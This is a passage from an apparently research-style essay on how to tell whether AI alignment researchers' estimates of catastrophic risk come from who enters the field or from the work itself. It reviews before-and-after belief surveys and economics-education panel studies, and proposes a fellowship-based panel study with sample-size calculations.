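The number of respondents limits what even a good questionnaire can detect. Suppose 125 alignment researchers and 125 other AI researchers answer, and the changes in their estimates typically differ from their group's average by about 15 points (the standard deviation). The margin of error on the difference between the two average changes would then be nearly 4 points either way. In the earlier worked example, the work itself added only 1 point beyond general drift. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,700 people in each group.

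## Measuring beliefs before and after people meet the arguments

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by asking for their p(doom) before and after presenting the arguments for AI risk. At least three studies have done this, with exposures lasting about five minutes, about an hour and eight weeks. The hour-long exposure seems to have raised worry the most, probably because of who took part.

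### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Soares himself, the president of MIRI, presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want, because they learn from human writing.

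About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered anonymous surveys both before and after. They chose among seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted into midpoints, so an answer of "40–60%" counted as 50%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because the middle answer moved up only one range. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

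| How much they had heard or read before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person, who had heard nothing at all, moved up. The 4-point fall among self-described experts comes from two people, who may each have moved down a single range in the middle of the scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but a change based on two people needs little explanation.

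The rest of the pattern looks like learning, since the people who said they had known the least changed their views the most. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk. People who had just changed their minds might conclude that they had known only "a little" before, and people who were unpersuaded might feel that they had already known "a great deal". The talk could therefore have created part of the pattern by changing how people described their earlier knowledge. Asking about familiarity in the first survey would have avoided this problem.

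### Worry that was there before the talk

Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the mean answer was 16.2%. The audience's mean was already 34 points higher than that before Soares's talk, and about 41 points higher after it. Roughly five-sixths of the final difference therefore existed before the talk.

Those 34 points may not all be due to selection. Worried people are more likely to spend an evening on a book with that title, but 73 of the 89 had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. Some of them may have been calm until they read the book, or another like it, a few months earlier. Whether their worry counts as selection depends, once again, on the date of entry.

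Earlier exposure to the arguments doesn't clearly explain the 34 points either. Before the talk, people who knew little about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. If hearing the arguments adds 12 points to a newcomer's estimate and the effect lasts, people who had heard them long ago should have given much higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps people who know little about AI risk come to such a talk only if they are already alarmed, while those who know a lot also come for professional reasons. In that case, exposure could have a lasting effect that a comparison among people who chose to attend would hide.

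The comparison with AI researchers is also rough. More than two years of AI progress separate the surveys, and the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised their answers. The researchers typed in a number, while the audience chose among ranges, five of which lay above 20%.

The answer format alone can change people's estimates. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Those who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates. Young attributed this to two of the buttons being for probabilities below 5%, which made very low answers seem more acceptable. The Harvard survey had only one range below 5%, so by the same reasoning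 its layout may have led people to give higher estimates.

### Would they have moved anyway?

Everyone at Harvard heard the talk, so there was no control group of similar people who answered the same questions at the same times without hearing the arguments. Grace and Young's poll shows why a control group is useful. In the main round, they gave each of 500 people one of eleven arguments and asked for a p(doom) before and after. One argument was a dummy. They introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only said that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

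People rated the dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven. It was the third worst at getting people to raise their estimates, but Grace thought that overall it looked a lot like the real arguments. Across the whole round, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The real arguments raised the average by only about 1.3 points. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and many people's written comments didn't match the direction of their change. The poll still suggests that when people answer the same question twice within a few minutes, a good part of the change in their answers is noise.

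Chance is very unlikely to explain the Harvard result. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 29 going up would be about one in 17,000. Something that evening led people to report more worry. It may have been the arguments, but it could also have been the speaker's manner, the mood in the room, or a wish to give the answer the organisers seemed to want.

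Attendees probably felt more pressure to please than usual, because the speaker was one of the researchers and they knew that he and Kestin would compare their answers from before and after. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The pressure could be measured by telling a random half of the audience that the organisers expected worry to rise, and the other half that they expected it to fall. If both halves gave similar answers, pressure to please would be a poor explanation for any change in their views. People who remember their first answer may also feel an opposite pressure to repeat it so that they seem consistent.

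Another difficulty is that forty people answered only the first survey. If all of them had kept their original estimates, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise completely, the forty would have had to become about 14 points less worried on average, which is hard to believe after that talk. So the dropouts make the size of the effect uncertain, but not so much its direction.

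Whether people's estimates rise or fall may depend on what they hear. In the first round of their poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. At Harvard, Kestin raised counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them. A study like this measures the effect of one presentation of the arguments. A newcomer's first reading list is also just one presentation, so two introductory courses on AI risk could move similar students in opposite directions.

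### Experts who read what they were given

The Harvard audience had chosen to come, whereas Field's survey software assigned each AI expert one of four passages at random. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, the control, was a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Reading took less than five minutes. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, such as that people overstate the catastrophic risks.

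The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They reacted similarly to Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario and to the *WIRED* article. Without the control passage, readers could easily have taken a small increase in concern as a sign that the warnings had persuaded the experts.

This result bears on Field's suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, some reading should make people less sceptical, but these experts weren't easily persuaded. Elsewhere in the same paper, Field describes them as resistant to changing their perspective, perhaps because they were defensive or already had coherent worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with the unfamiliarity explanation.

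Some of their written comments also look like disagreement. One expert, asked what was implausible in the reading, wrote, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints." Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence can make that objection, and learning the term wouldn't answer it.

But the experiment was too small and too mild to refute Field's suggestion. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a comparison of the three warnings with the *WIRED* article would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Before the reading, the academics and the safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on whether people overstate the risks, so an effect that closed nearly a quarter of that gap might still have looked like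 chance.

A five-minute excerpt doesn't make anyone familiar with a research literature. A better test would give a random half of the sceptics a proper course and see whether those who had known least changed their views most. Tailoring the material to each reader might also help, since none of Field's passages could address the objections of a reader who distrusted extrapolation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by responding to each person's reasons for it.

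### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave sceptics far more time. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. Their longer 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives the forecasts and many of the participants' reasons.

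Eleven participants were "concerned" (safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI) and eleven were "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists). They argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned invited experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

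The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
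| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. The shifts were more similar in odds, with the concerned group's median falling from 1:3 to 1:4 and the sceptics' rising by a factor of 1.2. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics' at the end, down from about 330 times. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

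Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, a response that had grown quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown now seemed more likely. These three account for about three-quarters of the fall in the group's mean. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think that a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the project defined it, and one gave no reason.

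The news may have been the main reason the concerned experts' estimates fell. The Harvard study took about an hour, so general drift during it was close to zero, but drift over eight weeks in the spring of 2023 may have been large. A control group of concerned experts who made forecasts in April and June without joining the debates would have shown how much their estimates fell anyway. The participant who went from 60% to 30% also shows how much an estimate can depend on what people expect governments to do, which the Harvard question excluded.

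The participants' explanations may not be reliable either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked members of the concerned group how various future policies would affect their forecasts, they often expected little change. Some of them then changed their forecasts substantially and attributed the change to policy, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier answers.

### Why the sceptics didn't move

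Herd claimed that people become more pessimistic the more seriously they think about the question. The median sceptic thought about it for 80 hours, with help from some of the people best able to make the case, and the group's median rose by 0.02 points. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, which counts against one reply Herd might make, that the sceptics hadn't really understood the arguments. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' list lacked one of the concerned group's arguments, that humanity's survival would itself need many things to go right. People can also list an argument without understanding it well.

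A stronger objection is that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, a superforecaster argued that if careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it weak, others probably shouldn't trust it much. Another commenter replied that failing to persuade people picked because they disagree is very different from failing to persuade a random group. The superforecaster admitted overstating the point. But one of the two specialists among the sceptics thought the result was still informative, because the sceptics could easily have started with low estimates, found flaws in their reasoning, and raised those estimates by a few points.

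The superforecaster's second reply was that a less selected group had already resisted persuasion. From June to October 2022, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had four months to discuss their forecasts and were rewarded for sharing persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

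The tournament strengthens the case that superforecasters are hard to persuade, but it also shows how selective the later project was. The eleven sceptics came from the tournament and qualified only if their forecast of extinction from AI was below 1%, so anyone the tournament had persuaded to go higher was presumably ineligible. The concerned group was selected in a similar way, because people who work on AI risk have usually heard the common objections and stayed worried. The project therefore found little change in belief among people whom earlier arguments had already failed to persuade.

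If people had weighed the evidence as the rules of probability require, they should have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that the deadlock may have persisted because people looked for evidence that they were right, since they run little risk of embarrassment on questions that nobody can settle for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

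The sceptics may have been wrong not to change their minds. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so this record doesn't favour either side's long-run estimate.

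Rosenberg and colleagues thought that much of the disagreement came from differences more basic than views about AI. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that such arguments often fail. A commenter wondered whether the concerned group trusted long arguments in general or was making an unjustified exception for this one. If they trust such arguments in general, they probably did so before entering the field, and this may partly explain why some researchers are easier to persuade than others.

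Such projects don't usually end in deadlock. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations on various subjects. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run an experiment together and look at the result, which isn't possible for a disagreement about the year 2100.

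### Regression to the mean

When researchers choose participants because their answers are unusually high or low, those participants' later answers will tend to be less extreme even if nobody learns anything. For example, 100 people might have a settled estimate of 20% for the risk from AI, but be equally likely to say 10% or 30% on any given day. If an organiser tests a talk on sceptics by inviting only those who said 10%, about half of them will say 10% afterwards and half will say 30%. Their average will rise to about 20% even if the talk changed nobody's mind. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It makes an argument, whether for worry or for calm, look more persuasive when it is tested on people chosen because they disagreed with it.

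Regression to the mean probably explains little of the change in the adversarial collaboration, even though the high median fell and the low one rose, as regression would predict. The institute chose the sceptics by their 2022 forecasts and the concerned group largely by recommendation, then asked everyone for a new forecast at the start. Most of the regression should have happened by then, so it wouldn't count as change during the project. Any study can take the same precaution by using one set of answers to choose people and a later set as the baseline.

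Regression to the mean is an even less likely explanation for the Harvard result. Nobody chose the audience by their answers, and people's first estimates didn't significantly predict whose estimates would change. Regression would have pulled high answers down as well as low answers up, so it couldn't easily have produced a rise across the whole audience.

### From hours to years

The Harvard audience's shift of 6 points in one hour can't sensibly be extrapolated to the ten thousand hours an alignment researcher may spend on the subject, because at that rate the audience would have reached certainty within a working day. Changes were smaller among people who already knew the arguments, which suggests that the effect levels off. But those were different people, and following the same people through ten talks might show something else.

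It also matters whether the change lasts. Kestin and Soares asked their second set of questions right after the event, and Field asked his in the same sitting as the reading. A short exchange can change someone's beliefs for a long time, as the chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories did. To find out whether the Harvard event did, someone unconnected with the speaker would have to ask the audience again after six months or so. AI news could also change people's minds in that time, so that survey would need a control group even more than the first one did.

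A job in alignment also involves much more than hearing arguments. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that theory would hardly move them but that real demonstrations would. Both they and the concerned group cared whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would be less worried if no such finding came. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the disagreement more than any other question the project examined, but only by about 5% when averaged over both possible answers. People who run safety experiments see this kind of evidence more often than people who attend book talks, so someone unmoved by 80 hours of debate might still change their mind, in either direction, after a year in a laboratory.

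New colleagues might change someone's beliefs as much as new evidence does. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if various groups had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030. For the concerned group, a change of mind among alignment researchers was one of the most informative things they could learn. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast at all in response, but would have paid attention if other superforecasters had changed their minds. The report's explanation is that people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of good evidence, which is reasonable. But someone who takes a job in alignment spends every day with new colleagues and will probably come to trust many of them, which an evening lecture or a debate with opponents can't reproduce.

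Short studies are more useful for the period before people enter the field. If one of the Harvard newcomers took an alignment job a year later, any worry she had gained from the talk would count as selection at entry. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to follow up with the audience to see who applied.

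## Following entrants over years and counting those who leave

Economists have argued since at least the early 1980s about whether studying economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose to study it. Their best evidence comes from panel studies, which survey or test the same people several times. Nobody seems to have published a panel study that follows people into alignment research, but the economics studies show what such a study could find and how it could go wrong.

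Every semester, the University of Zurich asked each student on the registration renewal form whether they wanted to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) used the records of 28,586 students over five semesters. Economics students gave to at least one fund in 61.8% of their decisions, compared with 68.7% for other students. Among new students, who had to decide before their first lecture, the figures were 68.0% and 72.8%. So almost 5 points of the 7-point gap existed before the students had studied any economics at the university.

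When Frey and Meier compared Zurich's economics students only with their own earlier decisions, they found no drop in giving at the advanced stage, which students reach by passing an exam after about two years. A drop had appeared when they compared different students. Allowing for age, sex and several other differences, advanced economics students were about 7 points less likely to give than the pattern among other students would predict. But many students fail the exam, so those who passed may have been less generous from the start. Someone who compares newcomers to alignment with veterans could likewise mistake a difference in who stayed for an effect of the work, and would have no old records to check against.

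The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that there is no effect. The study estimates that a student who started with a 68% chance of giving would have about a 64% chance after eight semesters of economics, not counting any change that affects all students. The margin of error around that 64% runs from about 53% to 74%, so even with 28,586 students, the study could not rule out a fairly large effect.

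Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington, which asked students each quarter whether they wanted to give $3 to either of two campaign groups. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman, 2011) reports that, among the 8,743 students, about 5% of economics majors gave to a left-leaning activist group in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For a group that lobbied for affordable tuition, the shares were 10% and almost 15%. Taking economics classes had no significant negative effect on economics majors' later giving, but it reduced giving among students with other majors.

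A study that followed only economics majors would have missed the people whose behaviour changed. The equivalent people in alignment are those who take a course or a fellowship and then return to other work. Bauman also suggested that the majors might have changed earlier, in high school. If so, whether that change counts as selection would again depend on the date used for entry.

The non-majors may not have become more selfish. On his blog, Standup Economist, Bauman quoted a passage from the paper that left open the possibility that they gave less to the activist group "because they become more educated". A rise in p(doom) could likewise come from learning something true, and following people for longer won't show whether it did.

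### Why the later studies disagree

*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a panel study that Girardi helped run at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. At the start and end of a semester, 207 students played games for real money and answered questions about policy. Most were taking intermediate microeconomics and the rest a nutrition course. The economics students started out much more favourable to markets and slightly less generous than the nutrition students, but both groups changed about as much over the semester. The one possible exception was that the economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration.

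A much larger study, *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025), did find that courses change students' politics. It used surveys in which about 300,000 American students described their politics on entering college and again on graduating. Economics and business students ended up about 0.14 standard deviations further right than natural science students who had started with similar views and plans. When colleges suddenly added places in business and economics, their graduates' politics also moved slightly to the right, which makes selection a less likely explanation.

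These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, slides on an earlier version of the Amherst study, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019) gave the immigration result as 0.33 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.13. If their other estimates were about as precise, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.25 standard deviations, including one of 0.14. The students in the larger study also had four years to change instead of one semester.

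Another survey suggests that courses may affect beliefs more than values. Espín surveyed more than 500 first-year and senior students. Economics students were already more self-interested than other students in their first year, but only the economics seniors were more likely than other students to expect higher unemployment benefits to make people unwilling to work. That would matter here because a p(doom) is also a belief. However, the survey compared different people at one time, and the Amherst panel found no change in what students believed about other people's selfishness.

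The effects of a short exposure, such as an hour's talk on AI risk, may also fade. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) reproduces a summary of an experiment in which people read that everyone is self-interested and then played games more selfishly. Girardi and colleagues suspected that such effects are temporary, because a semester of economics had so little effect.

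### Following people who apply for a fellowship

A fellowship is a good place to start a panel study of alignment researchers, because it has a start date, a list of names and many more applicants than places. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety that lasts about ten weeks, is an obvious candidate. According to an unsigned analysis, apparently by MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 120 received offers and about 63 others went on a waiting list. The analysis draws on records from five cohorts, so much of the administrative work is already done.

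Researchers would ask every applicant for their p(doom) before the fellowship made its decisions. They would ask all the applicants again each year, including the rejected ones, and record what work each person was doing. These data, together with a survey of machine-learning students on the same dates, would provide every term in the earlier identity.

The first round would already be informative. If applicants were more worried than machine-learning students, worry probably influences who applies. If the people who got offers were more worried than those who didn't, the selection process may favour worried applicants, perhaps unintentionally. For example, references from AI safety organisations predict who gets chosen better than other references do, and applicants who already know people at those organisations may be more worried than the rest.

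Applicants might exaggerate their worry if they guess that the selectors prefer high numbers. An outside team should therefore collect the answers and promise never to show them to the selectors. The team could also ask again after the decisions but before the fellowship starts. If accepted and rejected applicants both gave much lower numbers once their answers could no longer affect selection, the first answers were probably inflated.

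Researchers could test whether the work changes people's beliefs by comparing applicants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed. Comparing everyone who got in with everyone who didn't wouldn't be enough, because those groups differ in skill, experience and connections. The narrower comparison assumes that the two groups would have ended up equally worried, on average, if neither had got in. That is plausible if small differences in a score decided who got the last places, but less so if mentors gave those places to whoever seemed most concerned about AI.

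MATS has a numerical cutoff, but it comes too early in the selection process to help measure the fellowship's effect. In 2026, a score based on a language model's grading largely decided which 600 or so applicants reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them. Mentors rarely ranked applicants from the bottom tenth of that group, so people just above and just below the cutoff both had almost no chance of joining, and comparing them would reveal nothing about the fellowship. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also reports that some people who scored below the cutoff advanced through three other routes. It would be better to compare the last people on the mentors' lists who received offers with the first people on the waiting list.

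Rejected applicants may also enter the field anyway. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15% of them, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Suppose that three years later, 90% of those who barely got in are working in the field, but so are 40% of those who barely missed. If the work adds 5 points to a person's p(doom), the two groups will differ by only 2.5 points on average. Dividing that by the 50-point difference in participation recovers the 5 points, provided the admission decision itself didn't affect worry. But it might have, because a rejected applicant may find it comforting to conclude that the problem wasn't so serious.

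Instead of relying on a cutoff, the fellowship could choose its fellows as usual, then draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in the next cohort. Until the second group starts, any difference in average worry beyond chance should come from the fellowship. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year, so the wait would be about four months. Most fellows could wait that long, but the comparison could cover only the first few months of a career. It also assumes that the people who wait carry on as they would have without an offer. Some will start reading to prepare, which could make the fellowship's effect look smaller than it is. Mentors choose their own fellows, so a delay only works if the mentor is also taking part in the next cohort.

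To study effects over years, the fellowship could instead draw lots for its last few places among applicants who seem equally good. This would probably lower the quality of its fellows very little. In MATS's analysis, the information in applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so choosing between borderline applicants is already partly guesswork.

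Both comparisons include only people who applied. To compare entrants with people who never applied, researchers would have to follow machine-learning students of similar age and training, and assume that the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount if no one had entered the field. The result can depend on which students they choose. In Zurich, medical students' giving fell by about 17 points relative to arts students' when they moved on to a doctorate. Economists would therefore have seemed to grow more generous when compared with the medical students, but not when compared with the arts students.

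Comparing entrants with machine-learning students who are equally worried at the start can produce a false effect through regression to the mean. Suppose the entrants average 30% and machine-learning students average 10%, and a researcher picks students who answered 30%. If the correlation between students' answers from one year to the next is 0.7, those students will average about 24% the next time (10 + 0.7 × 20), even if students' views as a whole have not changed. If the entrants stay at 30%, the work will seem to have added 6 points. It is safer to choose students by age, subject and career stage, and to compare how much each group changed.

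### How many people it would take

The number of people needed depends mostly on how much individuals' answers move around. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 24 points. This is roughly in line with the safety leaders' survey, where the middle half of the answers spanned 36 points. (If those answers followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 27.) Suppose also that the correlation between a person's answers at the two dates is 0.7. The standard deviation of individual changes is then:

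24 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 18.6 points

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and only a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. To meet both conditions, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. So to detect an average change of 5 points in one group, they need:

(2.8 × 18.6 ÷ 5)² ≈ 109 people

That is enough to show that people's answers changed. To show that they changed by 5 points more than another group's, researchers need about twice as many people in each group, because chance affects both averages. The correlation of 0.7 is a guess, and it matters a lot:

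| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard deviation of changes | People needed in one group measured twice | People needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.0 points | 181 | 362 |
| 0.7 | 18.6 points | 109 | 217 |
| 0.9 | 10.7 points | 36 | 72 |

So the study should have about 220 people in each group, or about 600 in each if the effect were 3 points instead of 5.

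With random delays, MATS could reach 220 people in each group in a little over a year. Splitting each cohort of about 120 in half would give 240 in each group after four cohorts. The comparison at the cutoff would take much longer if people on the waiting list entered the field by another route. With about 63 people on each list, four cohorts would be enough if none of them did. But in the example where 40% did, the difference to detect was 2.5 points, so the study would need four times as many people, or about 870 in each group. That would take 14 cohorts, or nearly five years, even if everyone answered every survey, so several fellowships would have to pool their applicants.

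Machine-learning students are easy to find in large numbers, but comparing entrants with them depends on the most doubtful assumption of the three methods. A sensible study would use all three. If random delays and the comparison with students gave similar results for the first few months, we would have more reason to trust the students as a comparison group in later years, when the delayed entrants have joined and can no longer serve as one.

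Each cohort also needs its own comparison group, because the kind of person who gets in can change quickly. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, so a fellow from 2022 might not have got in three years later.

### Finding the people who left

Alumni surveys are the main evidence about what happens to fellows, and they probably miss many of the people who leave. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, in a job or independently. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were, to 90%, if all of them were.

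People who were slow to answer may have differed from the rest. The main results include only one person who worked on making AI more capable. A correction to the report mentions two more, who first answered in September 2024, too late to be counted. Of these three people, two worked on training new models at Anthropic, and one of those two also described the work as alignment. Three people are too few to prove much, but they show how someone can drop out of the results after moving to a different kind of work.

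Later figures have the same weakness. A MATS survey from late 2025 had 123 respondents, although the fellowship had trained more than 450 researchers by then. According to the analysis, those who answered were mostly engaged and successful alumni. MATS also says 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That category is broader than alignment research, so it could include people who moved from alignment to AI policy and therefore left the field as defined here.

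Very little is known about why people leave. In the 2024 survey, one person had been applying for safety jobs for years, found it too stressful to work on short-term grants, and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference. Another said the fellowship had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community, and that their interest had lessened. Fellows in the winter of 2023–24 told MATS that funding was a bigger obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start. None of these people said they had become less worried about AI. But the survey asked about careers, and someone who had decided that the danger was exaggerated might not have answered it.

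A panel study should ask people why they left, because their reasons help explain the departures, but those reasons won't be enough to separate departures over belief from the rest. Suppose two alignment researchers are offered the same much higher salary outside the field. One has a p(doom) of 5% and accepts, and the other has a p(doom) of 40% and refuses. The first can truthfully say that she left for the money, but she might have stayed if she had been more worried. To measure how much leaving depends on worry, the study should use the estimates people gave before they left, whatever reasons they gave for going.

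Asking every year would also show whether people changed their minds before or after leaving. If someone's p(doom) fell from 30% to 10% and they resigned a year later, they may have left because they were less worried. If they resigned at 30% and fell to 10% afterwards, the new job or new colleagues may have changed their mind, or they may have wanted to feel better about leaving. People can also leave because they have become more worried. Someone who decides that alignment research won't succeed in time may switch to campaigning for a slowdown, which makes the field look less worried on average.

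Burnout is harder to classify, since worry can contribute to it. A survey should ask about exhaustion while people are still in the job, so that researchers don't have to rely on an explanation given afterwards. Dismissals can be more informative, at least when an organisation runs out of money and closes a whole team, because the people who lose their jobs didn't choose to leave. If their worry faded over the next few years while that of former colleagues still in the field didn't, that would suggest that being in the field helps to keep people worried. Dismissing someone for disagreeing about the risk should instead count as selection by belief.

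### When people don't answer

Researchers can often find out from public profiles where alumni who don't respond to a survey work, but not what they believe. They can still calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 100 people rate their worry from 0% to 100% when they enter the field. Five years later, 70 of them answer again, and their average has risen by 5 percentage points. The 30 who don't answer averaged 20% at entry. If all 30 are now at 0%, the average for the whole group has fallen by 2.5 points. If all 30 are at 100%, it has risen by 27.5 points.

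That range is wide, but its lower end is fairly close to zero, because people who start at 20% can't fall by more than 20 points. Even in the worst case, then, the whole group's average worry can't have fallen much. Researchers could narrow the range by choosing ten of the 30 people who didn't respond at random and trying hard to reach them, with phone calls and a decent payment. If those ten had become 4 points less worried on average, the best estimate for the whole group would be a rise of 2.3 points.

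Missing answers are more likely to distort a comparison when one group replies more often than the other. Suppose 100 fellows start now and 100 have to wait, and 90 of the first group and 75 of the second answer the next survey. One solution is to calculate the difference between the groups twice, first without the 15 highest answers from the first group and then without its 15 lowest. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have answered either way lies between the two results, as long as starting the fellowship doesn't make anyone less likely to answer.

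Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer couldn't use this method. Only about 29% of the students who answered their first survey also answered the second, and the researchers didn't know what the others had ended up studying. Instead, they checked whether students' politics on entering college predicted who wouldn't answer the second survey. Among students who planned to study the same subject, it didn't. That is reassuring, but the check can't detect people who changed their minds later and stopped answering for that reason. A similar check would also miss alignment researchers who lost interest after they stopped worrying.

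### Using existing panels

Two existing panels could help, mainly by measuring general drift in worry about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has been collecting repeated forecasts about AI since 2025 from computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. If its surveys regularly included the fellowship study's p(doom) question with the same wording, they would show how much worry was changing among experts outside the field. But most of the panel's members already have established careers, so few are likely to move into alignment while it runs.

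The other is the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which recontacted some of the AI researchers who had answered a similar survey in 2016. In the group's combined forecast, the year by which machines would have an even chance of matching human abilities moved from 2062 to 2076. So few took part that even this 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant. The survey shows that researchers can find AI experts again after three years, but need to start with a large group.

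Grace and colleagues could go back to a much larger group, the 2,778 people who answered their 2023 survey. Asking them again would be an inexpensive way to measure drift, but it would reveal much less about people entering the field. Even if 2% of them had since moved into alignment and half of those answered, the new survey would include only about 28 people who had made the move.

Measuring drift matters more now than it did a few years ago. During 2026, AI models solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and did a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Someone who joined the field that spring and was more worried a year later might have learned something at work or just followed the news. Only a comparison with similar people outside the field can help distinguish these two explanations.

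Leaving out the comparison can be misleading, as the American students' politics show. Between entry and graduation, economics and business students became about 2 points more likely to call themselves liberal or far left, while students in general moved about 7 points in that direction. This difference first suggested that economics and business courses had kept their students from moving as far left as others. Someone who followed only the economics and business students would conclude that their courses had hardly affected their politics, or had moved them slightly to the left.

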